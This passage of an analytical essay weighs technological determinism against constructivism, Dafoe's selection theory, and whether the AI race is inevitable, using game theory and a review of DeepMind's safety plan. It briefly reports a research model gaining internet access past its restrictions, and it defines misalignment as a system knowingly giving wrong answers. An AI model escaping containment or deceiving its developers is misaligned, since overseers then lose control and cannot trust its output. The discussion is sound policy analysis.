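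Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, goes further, although he opposes determinism. He doubts that many scholars ever held the strict version, in which technology drives social change in law-like ways. Dafoe listed Langdon Winner among the older writers who gave technology a kind of autonomy. Dotson instead reads Winner and the French thinker Jacques Ellul as making the more political claim that technology escapes control because societies fail to examine it and leave the decisions to businesses, experts and markets. If Dotson is right, constructivists spent years refuting a position that hardly anyone in their field held. Defenders of the structural view now make a similar complaint about critics of AI safety.

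Dafoe proposed treating determinism as a matter of degree. His continuum runs from the view that technology develops by its own logic and people adapt to it, to the view that human choices explain everything. He described several positions in between to 80,000 Hours. The easiest to accept is that people build their politics into things, as planners did when they gave Paris straight boulevards that helped cavalry reach riots. A somewhat stronger claim is that large systems gather momentum, so dense, walkable centres are hard to get back once a country has spread its cities out for cars. Mild constructivists can agree with both claims.

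Dafoe also noticed that scholars' conclusions tend to follow their methods. Those who study a single invention up close find people with competing visions, dead ends and decisions that could have gone another way, while those who compare whole societies over centuries find patterns that nobody seems to have chosen. Dafoe thinks both groups can be right, each at its own scale. He imagines scientists who study waves by watching the wind and throwing stones into water. If a colleague reports that the water everywhere rises and falls with the position of the Moon, they would be wrong to dismiss this just because nobody can yet explain how the Moon moves water.

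The comparison with tides is fair to large-scale research, but theories about tides don't affect the tides themselves. Dafoe gives Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as one example of a large-scale pattern. Chip makers knew about the law and planned their research around it, which helped to keep it true. A regular trend can therefore result partly from people expecting it.

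### How competition could narrow the choices

Dafoe accepted that determinism needed a mechanism, and he proposed military-economic adaptationism. He says technology only opens a door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". When a technology appears, many groups can ignore it or use it however they like. But if one group uses it in a way that brings a military or economic advantage, the others have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Over time, the societies that remain come to resemble each other in the respects that competition rewards.

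Dafoe pictures selection in layers. Psychology and culture settle local matters, such as what two people build this afternoon. Anyone who wants to spread a way of living widely needs resources, and so faces economic competition. A rich society may still have to survive a stronger neighbour. In his thesis, Dafoe put the natural environment above these layers, because a civilisation can beat all its rivals and then exhaust its land.

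Selection can work slowly, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a new way of organising society starts with 1 percent of the world's resources, and the ratio of its resources to everyone else's grows by 1 percent a year. It would take about 460 years to reach half of the total, or about 94 years if the ratio grew by 5 percent a year. These figures leave out conquest and imitation, which can be much faster, but they suggest that when a competitor's advantage is small, other societies have a long time to live as they please.

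Dafoe expects change to come sooner because governments and companies can imagine what would defeat them and change course before anybody attacks. He calls this vicarious selection, a term he takes from a historian of aviation. Aircraft designers do something similar when they test a wing in a wind tunnel, which imitates the conditions that could destroy a plane, instead of crashing real planes. Vicarious selection explains how military competition could shape daily life even though wars are rare.

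His British example is electricity supply. Following the historian Thomas Hughes, he says that local power stations suited a tradition of local democracy until their cost became excessive around the Second World War and Britain adopted a national grid. But Parliament legislated for the grid in 1926, in peacetime, so the dates fit the theory less well than he suggests, and cost probably mattered more than conflict.

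Constructivists can still be right about their own cases. Dafoe treats military-economic adaptationism as part of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, which can also include constructivist accounts. When outside competition is weak, the groups arguing over a technology such as the bicycle select the design themselves. They may still argue under strong competition, but fewer designs and institutions survive. The disagreement is then partly about a factual question, how strong the competition is in a given case.

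### Tokugawa Japan and the American ships

Dafoe wanted to test the mechanism on a society that had rejected what competition required. Most societies make poor tests because they adapt early or copy neighbours they admire, and nobody can tell which motive came first. He chose Japan under the Tokugawa, the military government that ruled from 1603 to 1868.

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that Japan once had firearms and then "sort of uninvented" them. The government brought the gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, and the technology "was forgotten". Samurai stayed at the top of a feudal order for some two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships to force Japan to open to trade. He demonstrated his cannon, gave the Japanese white flags to raise if they wanted him to stop a bombardment, and promised to return with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval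 ended in the Meiji Restoration, in which reformers took power in the emperor's name and set out to learn all they could about Western industry. Dafoe thinks the Japanese had made a real choice, but that it lasted only as long as Western powers allowed it.

The first half of this story resembles *Giving Up the Gun*, a popular 1979 book in which Noel Perrin, a professor of English, claimed that Japan became almost free of guns after 1637. Enomoto (2018) reports in *Giving Up the Gun?* that Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account since the 1980s for lack of evidence. Village and domain records show that farmers had guns throughout the period.

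| Place | Year | Guns held by villagers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parts of the Kumamoto domain | 1634 | 1,630 |
| Parts of the Kumamoto domain | 1641 | 2,173 |
| Matsumoto domain | 1687 | More than 1,000 |
| Shiiba mountain villages | 1745 | 436 |
| Shiiba mountain villages | 1836 | 586 |

The warriors of Matsumoto had 200 guns, far fewer than the villagers had. In Shiiba in 1745, there was nearly one gun for every two households. After an uprising in 1637–38, the lord of the Karatsu domain confiscated 324 firearms from surviving rebels in his territory, but his successor returned them in 1639.

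Perrin's admirers often cite a 1588 edict, issued before the Tokugawa came to power, in which the ruler Hideyoshi Toyotomi ordered villagers to hand over swords, bows, spears and firearms. Enomoto explains that the edict's first article named all these weapons, but its second mentioned only swords and short swords. Officials mainly wanted to stop villagers from carrying swords, which marked a man as a warrior. They let villagers keep guns to hunt boar, deer and other animals that damaged crops.

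Dafoe is right about part of the policy. The Tokugawa government brought the main gunmaking centres under its control and paid gunsmiths a stipend whether or not they made guns, and output from the big workshops fell sharply. But perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 firearms remained in circulation, many of them old, and samurai schools wrote manuals that turned shooting into a martial art. The Japanese still knew how to use guns, but they mostly stopped using them on each other, and with no wars to fight they had little reason to improve them.

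The case therefore shows rulers keeping order at home while no foreign power was strong or interested enough to threaten them, rather than a people renouncing a useful weapon to preserve a way of life. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that the sea gave Japan a freedom that a country on the Asian steppe would not have had. That still fits Dafoe's theory, which predicts more freedom where competition is weak. But the case no longer illustrates a society refusing an advantage and later suffering for it, and it had been the theory's clearest example of that.

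Constructivists can also use the corrected story. The same matchlock was a weapon in a samurai's hands and a farm tool in a villager's, which is close to what they mean by interpretive flexibility. Enomoto describes an informal understanding between lords and villagers that neither side would shoot at the other, and they held back for generations even though they had guns. Villagers who brought guns to a protest fired them as signals. Villages also ran their own checks on gun use, and one refused to renew a man's permission because his neighbours thought him selfish.

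People in Tokugawa Japan kept their guns but limited their use, under a government that could punish misuse. An ordinance of 1610 forbade villagers to use bows, spears or guns in disputes over land or water, and threatened to destroy any village that disobeyed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that relations between countries lack such an authority. Tokugawa Japan therefore shows that people can restrain the use of a weapon without giving it up, but not that rival states can do the same without a higher authority.

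The second half of Dafoe's story holds up better. Nobody disputes that Perry's ships outclassed anything Japan had, or that the threat pushed Japanese leaders towards modern arms and industry. Still, *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (Walton, 2019) warns that military historians can slip into deterministic explanations without noticing. Villagers near Edo, the capital, had begun to treat guns as weapons again in the 1840s, before Perry came, because they feared armed outlaws. The American threat made a stronger military and industry hard to avoid, but it didn't determine that the new state would rule in the emperor's name or that, in 1876, it would stop former samurai from wearing swords in public.

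Military power has also pushed Japan away from firearms. Enomoto traces the country's strict modern gun laws to the Allied occupation after 1945, which ordered the government to collect weapons from civilians. The government resisted at first, but by the end of March 1946 officials had taken 384,212 hunting rifles and 897,786 Japanese swords, along with large numbers of military arms. So a victor can force a society to give up a technology as well as to adopt one, and the outcome then depends on what the victor wants. Dafoe's image of competition pushing everyone through a door leaves out this possibility.

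### "AGI ideology" and a realistic picture

Wiblin asked Dafoe whether moral outrage had driven the constructivists. He suggested they might have watched people adopt harmful technologies, heard the excuse that competition left no choice, and wanted to hold somebody responsible. Dafoe agreed that critics often argue this way, and that they now do so about AI. As he described their charge, supporters of what critics might call the "AGI ideology" talk as if artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, is bound to arrive with particular properties. Such talk, on this view, "deprives citizens of agency to reimagine what it could be".

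He answered that people trying to shape history need an accurate idea of what they can change. They should look for points where a change will last, and not waste effort where structural forces will cancel it out. He thinks the start of a large infrastructure investment is one such point, because changing course becomes harder once people have sunk money and built up expertise.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that wanting a different future is enough. But it assumes that someone can tell where structure will make change difficult, which Dafoe admits is hard. He discussed developing protective technologies early, as if engineers had invented the seatbelt before the car. To steer technology this way, people have to find two workable paths and predict where each leads, and he doubts they can usually do either. That uncertainty should also make people slower to rule out a path.

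Earlier in the same interview, he explained his move to DeepMind very differently. He said that at pivotal moments in history, a great deal depends on the ideas and character of the few people in the room, so he wanted to advise those who would probably make the decisions about AI. The two views are compatible, since a structure can leave room for choice at some points and not at others. But in the examples he gives, company leaders and their advisers have room for choice, while he warns outsiders against naive hopes. Constructivists would ask why the structure constrains citizens more than chief executives.

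### Competition as a belief and as an excuse

Leaders have reasons to call a change inevitable even when it isn't. Wyatt (2008), in *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism*, argued that scholars should study determinism as something people use. She called one type "justificatory", in which people appeal to the course of technology to defend what they are doing. Leonardi and Jackson (2004), in *Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers*, found that leaders of high-tech companies publicly told a story of technological inevitability that justified the direction in which they were taking their organisations. Particular executives decide to merge their companies, but saying that technology requires the merger makes objections look pointless.

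Dotson describes how such a belief can become self-fulfilling. Officials who assume that technology moves by its own logic see their job as helping the public adapt, and they stop examining the alternatives. New technologies then do govern society to some extent, which gives people more evidence that they always will. His example is "agribusiness", a word that promoters in the mid-twentieth-century United States used to present large industrial farms as the next stage of agriculture. The government supported such farms, partly because people accepted this story, and advocates of smaller and less chemical-intensive farming still struggle against the results.

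Vicarious selection makes Dafoe's theory especially vulnerable here. If governments adapt before anyone attacks them, they are acting on a belief about competition. That belief may be accurate, exaggerated or convenient, and an observer who sees only the adaptation can't tell which. Dafoe conceded to 80,000 Hours that one could "equally say" that an ideology of capitalism or military greatness drives the behaviour. He called this a methodological challenge but did not resolve it.

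Wiblin raised a version of this point with Dafoe, saying that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so it is hard to believe that fear of invasion drives its housing policy. Dafoe replied that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, but warnings about losing ground to an adversary still influence domestic politics in almost every country. This is true, but it supports Wyatt's view at least as much as Dafoe's, because a warning can influence politics whether or not it is correct.

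Still, a belief can be true even if it is useful to powerful people. Japanese reformers in the 1860s could use the Western threat to defeat their rivals at home, and the threat was real. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to find out how many of the societies that refused to adapt suffered for it, and whether the societies that adapted out of fear were ever in danger. A single case can't show this, particularly one as successful as Japan.

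### Structure within constructivism

Some of the sharpest complaints about constructivism come from scholars who also reject determinism. Winner, who had earlier criticised the language of risk, attacked constructivists in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993). Aibar (1996), in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, called Winner's 1991 conference address presenting the paper "somewhat provocative". Two of Winner's charges, that constructivists overlook excluded people and miss deeper political dynamics, are complaints about neglected structure. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, still found little work on structural factors and borrowed ideas from political economy and the sociology of organisations to fill the gap.

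The philosopher Andrew Feenberg has tried to fit capitalism into a constructivist theory. His *Critical Constructivism* sets out three claims that seem to conflict: technology does not follow a fixed path, capitalist and communist countries nevertheless ended up with similar systems of control from above, and engineers and managers mostly make technical choices on rational grounds, such as efficiency.

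A determinist would say that countries converged because modern machinery requires bosses. Feenberg answers that the Soviet Union imported the Western form of control along with technology and management methods from the capitalist West. That form had a social origin. Early factory owners needed work from people with no stake in the firm, so they introduced machines that took over craftsmen's skills and set the pace. Later engineers who started from these arrangements could rationally choose efficient designs and still reproduce the owners' power. Feenberg uses the term "operational autonomy" for managers' freedom to decide without answering to workers or neighbours.

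Feenberg's account of the market is very close to Dafoe's account of selection. Following Marx, he writes that capitalists must act in certain ways or "disappear from the scene", whatever their personal motives. Unlike Dafoe, he treats the market as something people established and can limit. When the public forced companies to deal with pollution, every firm had to change, and managers lost some operational autonomy. Engineers then turned the public's demand into designs. He cites the electric car, which serves both environmentalists and commuters.

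Dafoe could accept most of these facts and ask why Soviet planners imported Western factories. Fear of falling behind stronger rivals is an obvious candidate, and it drove Meiji Japan to do something similar. Pollution regulation also works best where one government can bind all the competitors. Feenberg says much less about rivalry between armed states, where Dafoe's theory is strongest. But he does show that a person can take competitive pressure as seriously as any structural analyst and still ask who set the terms of the competition and who might change them.

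The objection about inevitability calls for an account of how people created a competition and what could undo it. Dafoe's theory does not provide one, because it starts from competition and explains what follows. He accepts the constructivist point where rivalry is weak but openly rejects it where rivalry is strong, arguing that refusing a useful technology then mostly changes who benefits from it. Dafoe, one of the founders of the structural view, still holds the position these critics object to and has defended it against them in their own journal.

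He also gives constructivists their best argument against his theory. If military competition has declined as much as he says, something has changed the condition his theory depends on. Treaties, trade, nuclear deterrence and a more global culture are all possible causes, and people created all of them.

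## The AI race as a given condition or a choice

Most structural warnings about AI, like Dafoe's theory, start from competition, specifically the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Commentators usually describe two races, one among a few mostly American companies and one between the United States and China. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) reports an argument that the race between the countries largely explains the race among the companies. On this view, the US government leaves its companies free to race because it is competing with China, so nobody can control the companies until the two countries reach an agreement.

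Constructivists can accept that the US government believes it is in an AI race. They would ask who persuaded it of this, and whether acting on that belief keeps the race going.

### Why racing developers cut corners

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give a full version of the structural account. They argue that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety, so a developer who spends time and money on alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intended) falls behind a rival who doesn't. If both believe that the first to reach superintelligence could dominate the other, even a responsible developer has a reason to skip alignment work. A race also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to do safety research together. No regulator has authority over both the United States and China.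 Because developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone.

As with the railway timetables of 1914, this account doesn't require anyone to be malicious. But competition doesn't always make people less careful. Companies advertise safety when customers will pay for it. The pressure to cut corners is strongest when an accident would mostly harm outsiders, and when rivals are so close that a few weeks could decide who wins. A developer far ahead of the others, or too far behind to catch up, gains little by rushing. The account therefore predicts corner-cutting only under certain conditions, including what developers believe about how close their rivals are and how much the winner will get.

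Rendall and colleagues don't treat the race as inevitable. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, calls a race to superintelligence self-defeating and attributes the claim of inevitability to the race's advocates. The objection about inevitability applies to writers who infer "they have no choice" from "they are competing" without an argument. Structural analysts disagree about that inference.

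### Where rivalry comes from

International relations has its own constructivist tradition, which developed separately from the one in STS. Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what states make of it*, challenged neorealism, the theory that anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, forces them to compete for power and look after their own security. Wendt agreed, at least for the sake of argument, that states behave this way, but denied that anarchy explains it. American military power means something different to Canada than to Cuba, although both are weaker neighbours of the United States. The difference comes from what each country and the United States have learned to expect of each other.

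Wendt imagines two states meeting for the first time. Neorealists would advise each to assume the worst. Wendt replies that society would be impossible if people based every decision on worst-case assumptions, so they instead judge what is probable from how others act. One state makes a gesture, such as advancing or laying down its arms, and the other interprets it and responds. After enough exchanges, each settles on seeing the other as a friend or an enemy and defines its own interests accordingly. Two states that see each other as threats will take precautions, and each will read the other's precautions as proof that it was right. For this reason Wendt calls realism a self-fulfilling prophecy.

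Wendt concedes much to the structural view. He accepts that a single aggressive state can force all the rest to arm, because nobody else will protect them, which is close to Dafoe's argument about selection. That state does less damage if the others already trust each other enough to resist it together. Wendt also accepts that an established rivalry can be very hard to change, so his theory doesn't imply that an AI race would be easy to stop. His theory does show that the lack of a world government is not enough to explain a race, and that an explanation must include a history of what the rivals did and how each understood it.

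### Two games for the same players

Game theory can express part of this. In the following illustrative example, which uses invented numbers, two AI developers each decide whether to be careful or fast without knowing what the other will do. The table gives each developer's score in two games.

| Situation | Own score in game A | Own score in game B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both careful | 3 | 4 |
| Fast against a careful rival | 4 | 3 |
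| Careful against a fast rival | 0 | 0 |
| Both fast | 1 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the other developer is careful. In game A, a careful developer can expect to score 3p + 0(1 − p), or 3p. A fast developer can expect 4p + 1(1 − p), or 3p + 1, which is one point better whatever p is. Both developers therefore go fast and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Reassuring speeches can't solve it, because each developer would go fast even if it were certain that the other would be careful. The scores have to change, for instance through fines for developers who skip safety tests.

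In game B, a careful developer can expect 4p points, and a fast one 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Care is therefore better when p is greater than 2/3. At p = 0.7, care brings 2.8 points and speed 2.7. At p = 0.6, care brings 2.4 and speed 2.6. An alarming speech that lowers a developer's confidence that its rival will be careful from 70 to 60 percent is enough to make it go fast, and a rival that sees this does better by going fast too. The developers can settle into being careful together or racing together, and which they do depends on their beliefs about each other, not on the scores alone.

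A developer's beliefs about which game its rival is playing matter just as much. Suppose a developer is in game B but suspects that its rival is in game A and will go fast no matter what. If the developer puts the chance of that above one in three, p falls below 2/3 and going fast becomes the better choice. So two developers who would both rather be careful can end up racing because each has heard that the other only wants to win.

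Wendt points out in a footnote that repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game like B, which theorists call an assurance game. Suppose there is an even chance of another round after each round of game A. A developer could start out careful and, if its rival ever goes fast, go fast from then on. Two developers who both do this can each expect a total of 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + ... = 6. A developer who always goes fast would get 5 against such a rival, which would get 1, and two who always go fast would get 2 each. These totals are in the same order as the scores in game B, so a developer does better by starting out careful if it trusts its rival to do the same.

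But this works only if the players expect another round. Anyone who believes that the first to reach superintelligence will dominate permanently expects no later rounds and is back in game A. The scores also depend on beliefs about danger. If the winner would probably lose control of its own system, winning is worth much less than 4. Safety researchers who try to convince developers of this are in effect trying to move them from game A to game B.

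Structural models can therefore include an important part of the constructivist point, since beliefs decide the outcome in game B. But the mathematics works equally well for either game, and somebody still has to decide which one describes the world. *AI as a Trojan horse race*, a blog essay, shows why that decision matters in practice. Many people can be building AI quickly without that being each person's best selfish move. Only if it is their best selfish move could the situation support the argument that a developer must impose large risks on everyone else because coordination is hopeless.

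### Who said it was a race

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) traces American fears of losing the race back to 2017, when China announced a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had started a Manhattan Project for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models. The site warned that the bill would let China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz making the same argument against European-style regulation.

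Officials have also drawn opposite policies from the idea of an AI race. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, and its officials came to see this as a way to stop China from reaching AGI first. David Sacks, a White House adviser under President Trump, argued that America would win if the world, including China, ran on American technology. The government has since let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States has not consistently tried to race. If competition left the country no choice, two administrations would probably not have reached such different conclusions about what it required.

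Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, calls the race narrative a fiction in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). Rendall and colleagues quote the paper's conclusion that the story that China is racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance was constructed and promoted almost entirely by US-associated actors. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies, and many who promote the idea of a Chinese threat stand to gain from it directly.

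Transformer, in an article that draws on work with Ó hÉigeartaigh, reports that the Chinese government's most comprehensive AI blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. Beijing has not moved to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

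This is good evidence that China was not openly racing to superintelligence, but weaker evidence about what its leaders want, because public plans may not reveal secret ones. Low spending may reflect a shortage of chips, partly caused by American export controls, rather than a lack of interest. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does mention exploring paths to general AI. And a country that uses AI to strengthen its economy is still competing in the way Dafoe's theory predicts, even if it never tries to build superintelligence.

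Evidence that the rhetoric has changed Chinese behaviour is weaker. Transformer reports one remark from a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the US government released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark proves little, but it describes a necessary step in a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which one side's words weaken the advocates of caution on the other.

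### Safety researchers as critics and promoters

STS scholars study how governments help to create the futures they predict. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2022) compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, and cited international competition to explain why the state had to lead. Their visions of what AI was for differed a great deal, but each government put public money behind its own, which made that future more likely.

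Some critics say safety researchers also spread such stories. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023), an editorial in *Nature*, argues that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to control such a machine, which helps technology companies attract investment and resist regulation. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects that treating superintelligence as inevitable pushes aside questions about democratic government and corporate accountability.

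They have a case. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, reports that Altman and Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, say a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI first. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time for safety work, and soon afterwards started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, also funded two of the research organisations that, according to Transformer, seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Transformer discloses that the foundation is also its main funder.

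Forecasts can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings, "Slowdown" and "Race". Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls the scenario speculative science fiction and quotes a passage in which the developers believe they will lose catastrophically to China if they stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that Kokotajlo and colleagues predict a race without endorsing it. But an official convinced by the prediction will expect the other side to go fast, and in game B that expectation is enough to start a race.

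People who worry about extreme risks from AI were making the constructivist argument before most politicians had heard of AGI. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the risks of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race, and looked for ways of describing AI development that would encourage cooperation. They also recognised that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers. Slides from a talk by Ó hÉigeartaigh, which the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, list "Beliefs matter" among the features of an emerging race. Critics can fairly object that influential people close to the field kept using race rhetoric, but not that AI safety researchers overlooked its power.

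### What OpenAI's pauses can show

Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding them, on 18 August. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. By November, when OpenAI described this second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it was running frontier training without live internet access.

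A leading company was able to stop twice within two months despite the competition. But both pauses were short, and a developer whose model has got past its restrictions has selfish reasons to stop, even in game A, because the model may damage the developer's own business before it harms anyone else. The pauses therefore refute only the crudest version of the inevitability claim, that no company can ever stop, and don't show that a company could stop for a year.

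In Wendt's terms, a pause is also a gesture, and its effect depends on how rivals interpret it. Suppose a rival in game B is 60 percent confident that OpenAI is a careful developer, which is not enough to make care worthwhile for the rival. If a careful developer would pause after such an incident 90 percent of the time and a reckless one 45 percent, a pause raises the rival's confidence to 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.18), or 75 percent, and care becomes the better choice. But if a reckless developer would be just as likely to pause, the rival's confidence stays at 60 percent. A pause to repair a containment failure looks more like the second case, because almost any company would want to fix that.

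It is unclear whether OpenAI's rivals slowed down, sped up or ignored the pauses. The evidence would mainly be in their training schedules, which AI companies rarely publish. New models wouldn't settle the question either, since companies usually begin work on them months before release. The pauses are therefore poor evidence either that restraint spreads or that it only lets others catch up. A company that promised in advance to stop at a stated level of danger, and let outsiders check, would give rivals much more to respond to.

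Wendt's main example shows how demanding this can be. Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan and cut Soviet forces more deeply than he asked the West to cut its own, partly to remove the West's reasons for distrust. These steps required sacrifice and were hard to mistake for routine adjustments. But Wendt warned that such gestures soon fail if the other side does not reciprocate.

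### Who signed the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

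Direct competitors can evidently make promises together while they race, but a promise is weak evidence of care even in game B. A developer that plans to go fast scores 3 against a careful rival and only 2 against a fast one, so it too has a reason to sign and convince its rival that both will be careful. The incident alerts could matter more than the signatures, because they would let each company see some of what the others do. Without Google and Meta, though, the companies that signed still have to guess how two powerful rivals will behave, and the two governments in the larger race are also missing.

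American officials have made mixed statements about AI and China. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump saying that whoever wins AI wins, and that the United States is leading China and will keep leading. Reuters reported in early November that Trump did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. That condition makes American caution depend on how fast the United States believes China is moving, much as in game B. Earlier in 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Transformer also cites a Wall Street Journal report from about the same time that the two countries were considering official AI talks led by Bessent.

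Structural accounts of the AI race answer the objection about inevitability better than Dafoe's general theory. Cave, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Rendall and others describe how people create a race through speech and legislation, and what might stop it. They can do this because, like constructivists, they study particular speeches, companies and policies. An analyst who starts from the scores in game A skips that work and accepts a description of the rivals that some of the players have paid to promote.

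One proposal from Rendall and colleagues is that the United States and China do safety research together, so that whoever builds superintelligence first is more likely to know how to control it. This would help even if nobody can settle which game the two countries are in.

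## A company safety plan that names structural risks and sets them aside

Companies in the AI race also write safety plans, and some of the people who write them helped develop the structural view. In April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* how Google DeepMind intends to build AGI without severe harm, meaning incidents bad enough to significantly harm humanity. Dafoe is one of the 30 authors. They include a category for structural risks and cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay for it, but leave the whole category out of scope.

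### Four areas of risk

Shah and colleagues group harms by the kind of remedy they need. In misuse, a user tells the system to do something harmful that its developer did not want, such as helping to attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for example by giving convincing answers that it knows are wrong. In mistakes, the system causes harm without knowing it. An AI agent running a power grid might burn out a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance.

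The plan defines structural risks as harms that arise when several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and that could not have been prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or fixing one system's alignment or safety controls. An overview figure shortens this to harms "where no single agent is at fault" and lists the main drivers as "Incentives, culture, etc." The plan's four risk areas can overlap and aren't expected to cover everything.

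The short definition differs from the long one because it replaces a claim about what would have prevented the harm with a claim about blame. The earlier example of ten racing firms fits the long definition, since one careful firm would barely lower the risk, but every firm that skips the safety check is still at fault. Shah, the first author, had warned in 2023 that "structural" can suggest nobody in particular was in the wrong.

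Zwetsloot and Dafoe used their one-agent test to widen the search for causes. The DeepMind plan instead uses the test to put some harms in a separate category, which a company can leave for others to deal with. If structure is a way of looking at any risk, as Whittlestone and a co-author argued, the company would also have to ask how its own deadlines and incentives make misuse and misalignment more likely.

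Shah and colleagues discuss structural risks in places. They warn that competitive pressure could lead armed forces to deploy AI despite the danger of mistakes, and that developers might race to the bottom on safety. They also mention the *Challenger* disaster, in which senior managers did not take their subordinates' concerns seriously enough. But they use it to explain how an AI system might go wrong when it splits a task into parts, whereas Barkett and colleagues use it to explain how an AI company might go wrong.

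### Why the plan leaves structure out

Shah and colleagues give two main reasons for leaving structural risks out of scope. The category is much bigger than the others, and each risk in it often needs its own approach. Developers are also poorly placed to deal with these risks, which often require new norms or institutions. In the body of the paper, they add that deciding what counts as a solution may require a broader political discussion.

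The plan's examples of structural risks are wide-ranging. AI companions could distract people from more genuine pursuits, and people whose work AI takes over could lose their sense of achievement. AI systems could gradually take over political and economic responsibilities, help dictatorships last, or lock in a society's values because everyone asks the same assistant for moral advice. Deniable AI attacks could upset the balance between attack and defence. No single team could solve all of these problems, and few people would want Google to try alone.

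The reasons for setting structural risks aside are weaker for problems inside a company. The overview figure includes "culture" as a driver, and the long definition mentions changing one person or one system but not one organisation, so a weak safety culture like Uber's could count as structural. But Uber didn't need a new institution to put a second operator back in its cars, and an AI developer doesn't need one to change how its managers handle warnings.

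Timing is another difficulty. The body of the paper says that structural causes act slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. But it also says AI could plausibly automate AI research and speed up progress so much that people would have very little time to notice and respond to new problems. If so, work on norms and institutions may need to start before those problems appear.

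Shah and colleagues do think technical work can help. If developers learn to align models to any chosen target, governments can regulate models by "fuzzy specifications", rules that nobody can reduce to an exact test. For example, a legislature might require that AI companions not encourage emotional dependence, but the law would achieve little if developers could not train models to follow it. Better alignment would make any political decision easier to carry out, including a dictator's, so its effect on structural risk depends on who chooses the target.

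The authors call governance "equally if not more important" than technical work, but they give structural risks about one page, compared with about 14 for the chapter on addressing misuse and 38 for the one on misalignment. They also treat mistakes as out of scope, yet still list four ways to reduce them, including keeping AI out of extreme-stakes situations and deploying it in stages. For structural risks, they propose better alignment and leave the rest to future work.

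Someone also had to decide which harms are severe. Shah and colleagues leave the exact threshold to society, but they place a self-driving car crash below it because human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes too. The plan would therefore exclude the Tempe crash. That makes sense for a document about harm to humanity as a whole, but the public could already see in that crash how a company's incentives affected its safety decisions.

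### Which risks have thresholds

The DeepMind plan is a research agenda. The companies' working rules are in separate safety frameworks, which commit them to testing models and adding safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning that it can do certain dangerous things. The three companies' main frameworks are Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers' policies and starts with capability thresholds.

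| Framework | Weapons, hacking and manipulation | Other risks with thresholds |
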